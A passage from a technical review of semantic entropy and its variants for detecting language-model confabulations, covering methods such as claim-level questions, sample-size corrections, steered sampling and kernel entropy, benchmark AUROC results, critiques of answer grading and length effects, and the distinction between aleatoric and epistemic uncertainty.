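Clustering whole biographies fails because two versions rarely imply each other. Resampling a biography sentence by sentence doesn't work either, because one version of the second sentence may be about the person's family and another about their profession. Farquhar and colleagues noted that such a difference shows uncertainty about the order of the facts and says nothing about the facts themselves. They turned each claim into a set of short questions instead:

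1. A language model splits the passage into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim would answer, without giving away the claim's specific facts.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. It sees the text that came before the claim.
4. The program clusters the three new answers together with the original claim and computes the entropy by counting.
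5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

With four items per question (the original claim and three new answers), only five scores are possible: 0 if all agree, 0.56 if one differs, 0.69 for two pairs, 1.04 for one pair and two single answers, and 1.39 if all differ. Including the original claim guards against a misread question, because the score is 0.56 instead of 0 if the new answers agree with each other but not with the claim. GPT-4 often refused to answer, so the program assigns the maximum uncertainty when more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

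For the invented claim "She studied chemistry at Leeds", three questions might ask what she studied and three might ask where. If the model always answers chemistry but names a different university each time, the first three questions score zero and the other three score 1.39. The claim's score is the average, 0.69. This is half what it would score if both details were uncertain, so it helps to split the passage into very small claims.

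Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies yielded 150 claims, 45 of them false. The method had a higher AUROC than two ways of asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true, although one of the two was slightly better once the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims. The researchers agreed with every split of a passage into claims. Most errors came from the questions, which were sometimes poorly aimed or missed an obvious aspect of the claim. The model also sees the earlier text when it answers, so a false statement near the start could lead to the same false answer every time.

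### Meanings that ten samples miss

A meaning with a probability of 10% has a 35% chance of not appearing among ten samples, because 0.9¹⁰ is 0.35. For a meaning with a probability of 5%, the chance is 60%. Entropy estimated from only a few samples therefore tends to be too low.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* confirmed this by comparing estimates from a few samples with the entropy from 100. It also gave a rule of thumb for cases where the second most common meaning is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. If there are more than four meanings, the rarest will appear on average less than once in ten answers.

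Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from those they happened to catch. Species caught only once are the clue, since many of them suggest that there are others still to find. The paper applied this idea to the number of different meanings that a model could give in answer to a question, which it called the semantic alphabet size:

estimated number of meanings = *kn* / (*n* − *f*₁).

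Here *n* is the number of answers, *k* the number of meanings among them, and *f*₁ the number of meanings that appear exactly once. The ten Sotorasib answers contain three meanings, one of which appears once, so the estimate is 3 × 10/9, or 3.33. The formula divides by zero if all the answers differ in meaning, so the program also computes a second estimate from the judge's scores for all pairs of answers. It uses the second estimate if all the answers differ and the larger of the two otherwise.

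The program then corrects the entropy. If the second estimate is no higher than 3.33, the sample contains 3 of an estimated 3.33 meanings, or 90%. The program multiplies the cluster probabilities by 0.9 to leave room for unseen meanings, which gives 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. It then divides each term of the entropy formula by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear in ten samples, which is practically 100%, 86% and 61% respectively. This gives more weight to the rare meanings that appeared, to account for similar ones that did not. The corrected entropy is 1.00 nats instead of 0.80.

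In the paper's tests, the correction brought the estimate closer to the 100-sample value for every combination of the five models and four datasets. The largest improvements were on biomedical questions, where the typical error for Mistral 7B, a small open model, fell from about 1.4 nats to about 0.9. The correction can also overshoot, as it did for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on three questions where a very rare meaning appeared early.

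A more accurate entropy estimate helps detect errors only if it changes the order of the questions. The correction did change the order somewhat. Among eleven methods ranked by AUROC, the corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, while ordinary semantic entropy came between seventh and last. But the estimated number of meanings alone came between first and fourth. Sequence entropy came third or fourth, which casts some doubt on the view that differences in wording are just noise.

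Kuhn and colleagues had already found that simply counting the clusters worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA compared with 0.83 for their semantic entropy. The gap was larger on CoQA, where counting scored 0.66 and semantic entropy 0.77.

### Steering towards other answers

Aichberger and colleagues proposed a sampling method that looks for missed meanings instead of correcting for them. It steers the model towards answers with different meanings. Ordinary sampling finds such answers only by chance and often returns the same answer many times.

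The method starts from one complete answer, which the program gives to the entailment model as both sentences of a pair. The model labels the pair as entailment, and the program calculates how each token would have to change to push the label towards contradiction. From this it gets three scores for every possible token swap: how much the old token matters to the meaning, how far the new token would change the meaning, and how probable the new token is at that point under the language model. The program makes the swap with the best average score, deletes everything after it, and has the language model generate the rest of the sentence. For the next answer, it returns to the first one and makes the second-best swap.

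The language model's continuation determines whether replacing a word changes the answer's meaning. If the first answer to "Who proposed the theory of relativity?" is "Albert Einstein did", the program might replace "Einstein" with "Schweitzer". An uncertain model may then credit Schweitzer with the theory, while one that has learned the answer may write that Albert Schweitzer didn't propose it but Albert Einstein did, which leaves the meaning unchanged.

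Steering makes unlikely answers too common, so the program weights each answer by the probability that the model gave to the swapped-in token. An answer that needed a token with a probability of 2% counts a fiftieth as much as an ordinary one. The derivation of this weight assumes that the program would have chosen the same position for the swap whatever the rest of the original answer had been, which Aichberger and colleagues called a strong assumption.

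On CoQA, ten steered answers contained 74% more clusters than ten ordinary ones. The effect of steering on error detection depended heavily on the questions. Compared with ordinary sampling using the same corrected estimate, steering raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA by 0.06 to 0.10 for the four OPT models. The gain was about 0.01 or less on TriviaQA and almost zero on CoQA.

An example from TruthfulQA suggests why. When asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the model answered 4 July 1776, which the dataset marks as wrong. Five ordinary samples all repeated that date, so the semantic entropy would have been zero. Five steered samples gave five other dates, starting with 2 August 1776, when most delegates signed. Steering can expose some errors that look consistent in ten samples, if the model still gives the alternatives some probability. It requires access to the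 token probabilities and a way to make the model continue from a partial answer, which not every commercial service offers.

### Degrees of similarity

Clustering treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as no more alike than two contradictory dates. In 2024, Alexander Nikitin and colleagues introduced kernel language entropy, which uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of clusters.

As *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* describes the method, the program first gives each pair of answers a weight. The judge looks at the pair in both directions, and each direction contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The program puts the weights into a matrix called the graph Laplacian, *L*, which has each answer's total weight on the diagonal and the negative of each pair's weight everywhere else. It then computes the heat kernel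 *e*^(−*tL*). This describes how heat would spread between the answers if the weights were the widths of pipes connecting them, and *t*, usually 0.3, sets how long it spreads. After rescaling so that the diagonal adds up to one, the result is a matrix *K*. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, give the uncertainty as

*H*(*K*) = −Tr(*K* ln *K*) = −(*λ*₁ ln *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ ln *λ*₂ + …).

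Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the *λ*s are the eigenvalues of *K*, numbers that describe the matrix and don't depend on the order of the answers. They are never negative and add up to one, so the usual entropy formula applies to them as if they were probabilities.

With only two answers, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

| How the two answers relate | Weight | Semantic entropy, by counting | Kernel language entropy |
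|---|---|---|---|
| Each implies the other | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Only one implies the other | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Neither implies or contradicts the other | 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| They contradict each other | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The kernel version correctly gives the year and the full date a score between those of a paraphrase and a contradiction. However, its scores can't be read directly as nats. Two identical answers score 0.54 and ten identical answers score 0.15, so a threshold chosen for one number of samples will not suit another.

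On Falcon 7B Instruct, a small open model, Dong and colleagues found that kernel language entropy had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.05 higher than that of semantic entropy on all four of their datasets. Kernel language entropy ranked between first and third among the eleven methods.

Semantic density, which Qiu and Miikkulainen proposed in 2024, also uses degrees of similarity, but it scores an individual answer instead of the question. It averages the similarity of the sampled answers to that answer, weighted by their probabilities. In the Sotorasib example, if the three mutations contradict one another and all ten answers have equal weight, a reply of G12C has a density of 0.7 and a reply of G12V has a density of 0.1. Semantic entropy gives both replies the same score of 0.80, even though G12V belongs to a small minority of the samples.

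Li and Du (2026) present a more recent variant in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. They let each answer belong to several groups to different degrees, to avoid clusters that depend on the order of the answers. This worked better than assigning each answer to one group on all four of their datasets.

They also replaced the usual entropy with Rényi entropy, ln(∑ *λ*ᵢ^*α*)/(1 − *α*), where a higher *α* gives less influence to rare meanings. An *α* of about 2 worked best. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, Rényi entropy with *α* = 2 is 0.62 nats, while the usual entropy is 0.80. Their method had the highest or second-highest AUROC for most combinations of model and dataset.

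This seems to conflict with the success of counting meanings, which gives a rare meaning as much influence as a common one. Counting probably works because clustering has already removed small differences. A similarity matrix keeps these differences as many small eigenvalues, and at a low *α* each one acts like an extra meaning. Li and Du likewise blamed sampling noise and spurious differences for the poor results at low values of *α*. The weight given to rare meanings should therefore depend on how well the earlier steps have filtered out noise.

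### Answers that differ without conflicting

A similarity score doesn't show which of two answers implies the other. "1 October 1998" implies "1998" but not the reverse, so "1998" is some evidence for the full date and no evidence against it. Dong and colleagues use the direction of implication in their logical graphs.

Their program clusters the answers by bidirectional entailment as usual, and then draws an arrow from one cluster to another if the first implies the second. The clusters to which no arrow points are the most specific answers, which they call roots. Each root receives its own probability plus that of every cluster it implies. The program rescales these totals to add up to one and calculates their entropy. Finally, it multiplies the entropy by 1 + *I*, where *I* is the share of pairs of roots that contradict each other:

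*U* = (1 + *I*) × *H*(roots).

In the BSkyB example, two of the three sampled answers were "1 October 1998" and one was "1998". The full date is the only root and receives all the probability, so the score is zero. Semantic entropy was 0.64 nats, which caused a false alarm.

Adding the invented answer "3 March 1998" produces two roots. The two October answers and the year-only answer count toward the October date, giving it 3/4. The March answer and the year-only answer count toward the March date, giving it 2/4. Rescaled, these are 60% and 40%, with an entropy of 0.67. The roots contradict each other, so *I* is 1 and the final score is 1.35, compared with a semantic entropy of 1.04 for the same four answers. The year-only answer supports both dates without merging them, which is impossible with separate clusters.

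Dong and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Across 96 combinations of model, dataset and measure of quality, their score was the best in about half and had the best average rank. For Falcon 7B Instruct, the AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | Logical graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.849 |
| SQuAD | 0.667 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
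| BioASQ | 0.678 | 0.718 | 0.726 |
| Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.752 |

The margins of error are about 0.04 to 0.05, so the lead over kernel language entropy could easily be chance. The lead over semantic entropy is more convincing because, as the theory predicts, it tended to be larger where more questions had answers that implied one another (correlation 0.57). Such questions were common, ranging from 64% on TriviaQA to 93% on SQuAD, averaged over the models.

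Dong and colleagues also wrote that their score equals semantic entropy when no answer implies another. By their formula, this is true only if no answers contradict each other either. For two contradictory drug targets with a probability of 50% each, semantic entropy is 0.69 nats and their score is 1.39. Their method can therefore rank questions differently from semantic entropy even when no answer implies another, and the new ranking may be better or worse.

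A more practical problem is that the method counts vague answers as support for more detailed ones. Suppose a model answers "1998" nine times and "3 March 1998" once. The March date is the only root and receives all the probability, so the score is zero, while semantic entropy would be 0.33. The zero score does no harm if the model's reply is "1998", but if the reply is the March date, a user who needs the exact day gets a date that appeared in only one of the ten samples, along with the lowest possible risk score.

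## How well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers

Most of the variants described so far beat plain semantic entropy by only a few hundredths of AUROC. Published results on how well semantic entropy predicts errors vary much more, from an AUROC of about 0.85 to worse than guessing. Much of this spread comes from how researchers graded the answers and which version of the method they ran.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

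Kuhn and colleagues ran the first test on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. For TriviaQA, they gave the model ten sample questions with answers to show it the format. The largest model correctly answered 51% of the TriviaQA questions and 82% of the CoQA questions.

For that model, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, only slightly above the 0.80 and 0.75 of length-normalised sequence entropy. Its advantage grew with the number of samples and the size of the model.

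The other main alternative was P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had proposed in 2022. The model sees several of its own sampled answers and one proposed answer, and judges whether the proposed answer is true. The score is the probability it assigns to "true". P(True) did far worse than semantic entropy in 2023, though the comparison was somewhat unfair. Kadavath's team had used a 52-billion-parameter model and 20 worked examples, while Kuhn and colleagues were limited to 30 billion parameters and ten examples.

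The 2024 study was much broader. Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets. That made 30 pairings of model and task, with 400 test questions per dataset. They asked for one brief sentence per answer. They also withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes when they could read them. The average results were:

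| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Sequence entropy, length-normalised | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

The trained classifier is a simple probe that uses the model's final internal activations to predict whether the model answered correctly. Semantic entropy needs no training, but the probe must be trained on questions with known answers. It got worse when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, which is a serious weakness for a system that has to handle unfamiliar questions.

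Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Real scores don't, so this is only a rough guide to what these AUROCs mean in practice. If a developer sets the threshold so that the system withholds 20% of its right answers, it would also withhold about 62% of its wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, and about 45% with an AUROC of 0.69. The difference in the table is therefore useful, but even the better method would let through more than a third of the wrong answers.

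Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, so it may compare better with semantic entropy on today's models than it did on Llama 2. Farquhar and colleagues gave no standard errors for the averages, and argued that the consistency of results across datasets is a better indication of how much the numbers might vary.

They called these results a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. The AUROC counts every wrong answer, including consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect, which lower the score. They also argued that confabulations must be a main kind of error, because the classifier can learn to detect other kinds and still did worse than semantic entropy. That argument is weaker, because a simple classifier trained on 400 questions may just be a poor detector, in which case its low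 score is little evidence of which errors are common.

Their test used biographies written by GPT-4, a leading model at the time, but it covered only 21 people, so a few unusual biographies could have changed the result. It also included no competing methods that use token probabilities or activations, because the researchers couldn't access that data for GPT-4.

### Grading by word overlap

The accuracy of an AUROC depends on the accuracy of the labels that mark answers as right or wrong. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues assigned these labels with ROUGE-L, a measure originally developed for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, even if other words come in between. It then calculates the sequence's share of each text and combines the two shares into a score from 0 to 1. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer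 as right if it scored above 0.3.

Scoring by word overlap can misjudge both correct and incorrect answers. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong, because five of its six words are not in the reference. If the reference is "KRAS G12C", the answer "KRAS G12D" names the wrong mutation but scores 0.5 and counts as right, because one of its two words matches.

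*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of grading answers from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. One was ROUGE-L, and the other was GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that compared the meaning of each answer with the reference. Three people also graded 200 of Mistral's answers. Each method found 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But when ROUGE-L marked an answer as wrong, people agreed only 40% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably does better on a random sample.

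For semantic entropy, changing the grader had mixed effects:

| Model | Dataset | AUROC, word overlap | AUROC, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Open | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SQuAD | 0.707 | 0.705 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| Mistral 7B | NQ-Open | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Mistral 7B | SQuAD | 0.784 | 0.701 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.726 | 0.707 |

The average rose slightly for Llama, from 0.751 to 0.760, and fell for Mistral, from 0.782 to 0.712. Other methods' scores fell more. The worst case was perplexity, a score that rises as the tokens of a single answer become less probable on average. Its AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues reported a 45.9% drop, but they divided by the lower figure. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%.

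The criticism applies to the 2023 study but probably doesn't overturn it. Kuhn and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand on each dataset and found that ROUGE-L graded 96% of them correctly on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. The sample questions led OPT to answer TriviaQA in a few words, and short answers are the easiest to grade by word overlap. Janiak's team likewise found that the two graders usually agreed more when the models were given five examples first. Stricter word-overlap thresholds also left the 2023 results on TriviaQA almost unchanged. On CoQA, though, semantic entropy led by only 0.014, which is not very convincing when 11% of the labels are wrong.

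The criticism mostly does not apply to the 2024 study, which used word overlap only in an additional experiment with very short answers. Farquhar and colleagues knew that word overlap fails for whole sentences, so they used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference, and they checked its judgments against human ones. Janiak and colleagues cited the 2024 paper as a precedent for their threshold of 0.3, but that threshold comes from the 2023 paper. Their averages with a model judge, 0.76 and 0.71, are lower than 0.79, but not dramatically.

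### How far answer length alone gets

A more awkward finding was that answer length predicts errors nearly as well as semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues tried three simple scores: the length of one answer, the average length of several sampled answers, and how much those lengths varied (their standard deviation). With the model judge and five examples in the prompt, the average AUROCs over three datasets were:

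| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Average length | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

On average, semantic entropy still predicted wrong answers better than every length score. Variation in length came close for Llama but did poorly for Mistral, so a developer who chose it in advance might have got poor predictions. Average length was more dependable, and for Mistral on SQuAD it scored 0.705 against semantic entropy's 0.698. Both length scores require several sampled answers, so the only computation they avoid is comparing meanings. The length of a single answer takes almost no computation to measure, and for Mistral it scored only 0.04 below semantic entropy.

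Wrong answers were longer on average even when the model judge graded them, so grading by word overlap cannot fully explain the effect. The researchers suggested that a model adds context to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to more. But word overlap does exaggerate the effect, because it marks almost any long answer as wrong. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times without changing any facts, an AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

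Semantic entropy correlated with answer length, at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. Some correlation would be expected if models are less certain when they write more. But longer answers are also more likely to be put in separate clusters because they differ in a minor detail. Semantic entropy would then partly measure length, which takes less compute to measure directly.

This criticism applies to the 2024 study. Its main comparison did not test answer length as a predictor, and answer lengths varied considerably despite the request for a brief sentence, with a mean of 96 characters and a standard deviation of 70. It is therefore hard to tell how close a simple character count could have come to the 0.790.

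### Low scores in the 2026 benchmarks

Semantic entropy did much worse in the broadest recent comparison. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, which covered ordinary questions, summaries, mathematics, computer code and instructions for using software tools. All the methods scored the same replies, which GPT-4o-mini graded. The table gives the average AUROC of semantic entropy and two simpler methods. Lexical similarity measures how many words the sampled answers share, and perplexity needs only one answer.

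| Model | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

At an AUROC of 0.60, a threshold that withholds 20% of the right answers would catch only about 31% of the wrong ones, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. A larger model did not help much. On the seven datasets that Li and colleagues also ran with Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.72 for perplexity, which scored higher on all seven.

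Some of the decline comes from harder tasks. Two solutions to a maths problem can reach the same result by different steps, so neither text implies the other, and semantic entropy counts them as different answers. On the two sets of school maths problems, its score for predicting wrong answers averaged 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same as guessing.

Harder tasks cannot fully explain semantic entropy's lower scores, because it also did worse on trivia. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, Janiak and colleagues measured 0.832 for semantic entropy and 0.789 for perplexity without examples in the prompt. In *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy scored 0.709 and perplexity 0.910 with the same model and dataset. If the only difference were less favourable questions or grading, both scores would probably have fallen, but perplexity's rose.

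The two teams ran different versions of semantic entropy. Li and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten and used a different entailment model, because the usual one did not work with their software. They also weighted each answer by its probability, and their description doesn't mention length normalisation. If they left it out, that alone could make semantic entropy much worse at predicting wrong answers. Suppose two sampled answers contradict each other and have log probabilities of −20 and −25. The first would get 99.3% of the weight, and the entropy would be 0.04 nats instead of the 0.69 obtained by counting the answers equally. The log probabilities of long answers can easily differ by more than 5, so the entropy would be close to zero on many questions however much the answers disagreed.

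Lexical similarity scored higher than semantic entropy for all four models in the table, using the same five samples. So the samples contained useful evidence of errors that this version of semantic entropy missed. The benchmark gives anyone planning to install the method reason to doubt that they will get the published 0.790, but it is weaker evidence about what a careful implementation could achieve.

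SAPLMA, a classifier that Li and colleagues trained on each model's activations, averaged between 0.73 and 0.78 for the four models. Trained classifiers can evidently do much better than the one in the 2024 study did, so the fact that semantic entropy outperformed that classifier is not good evidence that confabulations are a principal kind of error.

In *HalluScan*, a much smaller benchmark, Cherif (2026) tested six methods on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer worked best, with an AUROC of 0.688, followed by measuring agreement among five sampled answers, with 0.638. Semantic entropy was one of three methods that tended to give higher risk scores to right answers than to wrong ones.

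Cherif attributed the reversal to the small size of the models, but pooling the questions may have contributed. The error rate differed by a factor of 37 between the three subject areas. A model might get nearly everything wrong in one area, where it answers in a word or two, and nearly everything right in another, where it writes long and varied sentences. High entropy would then be associated with right answers in the pooled data, even if it predicted errors within each area. Cherif reversed the scores in a further analysis, but a developer would need graded answers to know that they needed reversing.

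### Retrieved documents and other languages

Many commercial systems look up documents and have a model write an answer from them. One kind of mistake is a statement that the documents don't support, which the model can repeat every time. *OpenHalDet* includes RAGTruth, a dataset of such tasks, on which semantic entropy scored 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.60 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.61 for Qwen3 8B and 0.58 for Qwen3 14B.

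The low scores may again be due more to comparing whole answers than to the samples. SelfCheckGPT, a method that checks each sentence of the reply for contradictions with the sampled answers, used the same five samples and scored 0.71, 0.61, 0.68 and 0.70. Unlike clustering, a sentence-by-sentence check can account for partial agreement. But the benchmark did not include answer length among its 16 methods, so some of this advantage could also come from differences in length.

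On CoQA, where the model also has a passage to read, semantic entropy scored 0.77 in the early work from 2023 and between 0.55 and 0.62 in *OpenHalDet*. The models, grading and implementation all changed between the two, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

Results from other languages are more encouraging. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested semantic entropy, a version of SelfCheckGPT and a classifier trained on internal activations, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Models are trained on far less text in Bengali or Urdu than in English, so they make more mistakes in those languages. When asked for the capital of Irion County in Texas, the largest Llama model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but it answered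 Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

The drop in detection performance was often several times smaller than the drop in accuracy, and detection was sometimes better than in English. The classifier did better than the two sampling methods, but only if its training data included the language being tested.

Datta and colleagues grouped the answers for semantic entropy with a multilingual sentence encoder instead of an entailment model. They put two answers together if their similarity exceeded 0.75, a threshold that native speakers helped to choose. Hoche and colleagues found that an encoder can rate two conflicting answers as nearly identical, so this method may group answers that disagree. The risk is probably smaller for questions about capitals and countries, where a different answer is usually a completely different name.

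A system can be less safe in one language than in another even if its AUROC is the same in both. Suppose a check catches 70% of wrong answers in both English and Bengali. If the model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong in English and 60 of 100 wrong in Bengali, the check will miss six errors in English and 18 in Bengali.

### The models behind the numbers

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. OPT dates from 2022, and the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models in the 2024 study date from 2023. More recent studies used newer models, but none with more than 70 billion parameters. Only GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, was near the frontier when researchers tested it, and that test covered just 150 claims. None of the studies tested a model comparable to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

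The best reason to expect similar results on stronger models is that AUROC stayed steady between 7 and 70 billion parameters in the 2024 study and rose with model size in the 2023 study. But current models differ from those in more than size, and they may make different kinds of mistakes. Training a model to decline questions when its uncertainty is high should mainly remove confabulations, because those are the answers with high uncertainty. A larger share of the remaining errors would then be consistent ones, so semantic entropy could have a lower AUROC on such a model than on Llama 2, even though the model is more reliable.

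## Questions with more than one right answer

Most of the tests described so far used questions with a single right answer, so when the sampled answers disagreed, some had to be wrong. Many real questions have more than one right answer. If someone asks which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, metformin, a sulfonylurea and a DPP-4 inhibitor are all plausible answers. A model that gives each of them some of the time has high semantic entropy even though it hasn't made a mistake.

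### One number for two situations

Suppose a model answers two questions with the following invented probabilities. When asked for a component of the fire triangle, the three things that a fire needs, it answers heat, fuel or oxygen a third of the time each. When asked for the target of sotorasib, it answers G12C, G12D or G12V a third of the time each, because it has learned only that the target is some KRAS mutation. The semantic entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, in both cases, even though every answer about fire is right and two thirds of the answers about sotorasib are wrong.

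The uncertainty about fire is aleatoric. Several answers are acceptable or likely, so even a perfectly informed model would be uncertain. The uncertainty about sotorasib is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge that better training could fix.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, made this distinction exact by comparing the model's distribution over meanings, *p*, with the true distribution of answers, *p*\*:

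−∑ *p*\* ln *p* = −∑ *p*\* ln *p*\* + ∑ *p*\* ln(*p*\*/*p*)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the entropy of the true distribution. The last term is the epistemic part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the model matches the true distribution and grows as the model gives right answers too little probability.

| Question | Semantic entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
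|---|---|---|---|
| A component of the fire triangle | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| The target of sotorasib | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, proposed that a system look up the answer or abstain if the model lacks knowledge, and offer one or more of the answers if several are right. Vague questions also cause aleatoric uncertainty, and for those the system should ask the user what they meant. Semantic entropy alone doesn't show which response is appropriate.

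### Why it works on trivia

When a question has only one right answer, aleatoric uncertainty is zero and epistemic uncertainty is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. Tomov and colleagues proved that semantic entropy must track epistemic uncertainty in this case.

High entropy limits how probable any answer can be. With three possible answers and an entropy of 0.90 nats, no answer can have a probability above about 64%. This limit also applies to the right answer, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.44 nats.

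Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. At 0.325 nats or less, one answer must have a probability of at least 90%, but it could be wrong. A model with a low average loss (the mean of −ln *p* for the right answers) cannot be confidently wrong very often, because each such error has a loss of at least 2.30 nats. Suppose the average loss is 0.2 nats and the model is this confident on half of the questions. The confident answer is then right at least 1 − 0.2/(2.30 × 0.5), or about 83%, of the time. The remaining cases are consistent errors, which are a separate problem.

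Both arguments fail when several answers can be right. Whatever distribution of answers a model produces, the true distribution could match it exactly, making the epistemic uncertainty zero. But the only right answer could also be the one the model considers least likely, making the epistemic uncertainty at least ln *K* for *K* possible answers. A formula that uses only the model's probabilities cannot distinguish these cases, even with unlimited samples.

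The proof doesn't cover methods that use other information, such as what the answers say. A reader can see that "heat" and "fuel" are compatible answers to the fire question, while a drug's official target can hardly be both G12C and G12D. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a method that judges whether the answers are compatible.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. The usual measure for a group of models is mutual information, the entropy of their pooled answers minus the average entropy of each model's own answers. It is high when different models give different answers. But if one model always answers heat, another fuel and a third oxygen, the mutual information is as high as it can be, even though the pooled answers match the truth perfectly.

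### Scores against a known spread

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed the true distribution of answers to each question, which they estimated from how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia. They took questions from two existing sets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and used a model to reword each one so that it asked for exactly one answer. They then searched about 65 million passages for a keyword from the question together with each right answer, and had another model check whether each passage stated the fact.

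The question about the fire triangle had 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%. The question about a princess in the film *Frozen* had 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions. In total, 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA remained.

The score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with more epistemic uncertainty also has the higher semantic entropy. It reads like an AUROC, with 0.5 for guessing:

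| Model | TriviaQA | Reworded MAQA | Reworded AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat version | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, chat version | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Mutual information's scores on three models fell even further, from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to about 0.5 on MAQA. Probes trained on the models' activations did slightly better on MAQA, scoring 0.56 to 0.65. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many of the methods ranked questions backwards.

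The contrast was larger in bigger models. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. A small model's answers often vary because it has learned none of the right ones and is guessing, while a large model's answers are more likely to vary because it has learned several right ones.

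These results are less damaging than they look, because most users have little reason to want a model to reproduce the frequency of facts in Wikipedia. A model that always answers "heat" to the fire question is never wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty by this definition is about 1.9 nats because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. (This calculation gives answers that never appear a probability of 1%, as the researchers did.) The chat versions gave the same answer every time to most questions, even those with several right answers. The experiment therefore shows that semantic entropy can't measure how closely a model matches Wikipedia's frequencies, but it doesn't settle whether semantic entropy can still predict wrong answers.

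### When any right answer counts

The study that introduced the MAQA questions did predict wrong answers, and its results were milder. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, collected 2,042 questions with several right answers each and asked models to list them all. They tested two relatives of semantic entropy: the entropy of the model's choice of the first token of each answer, and the agreement among five responses, judged by exact match. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROCs were:

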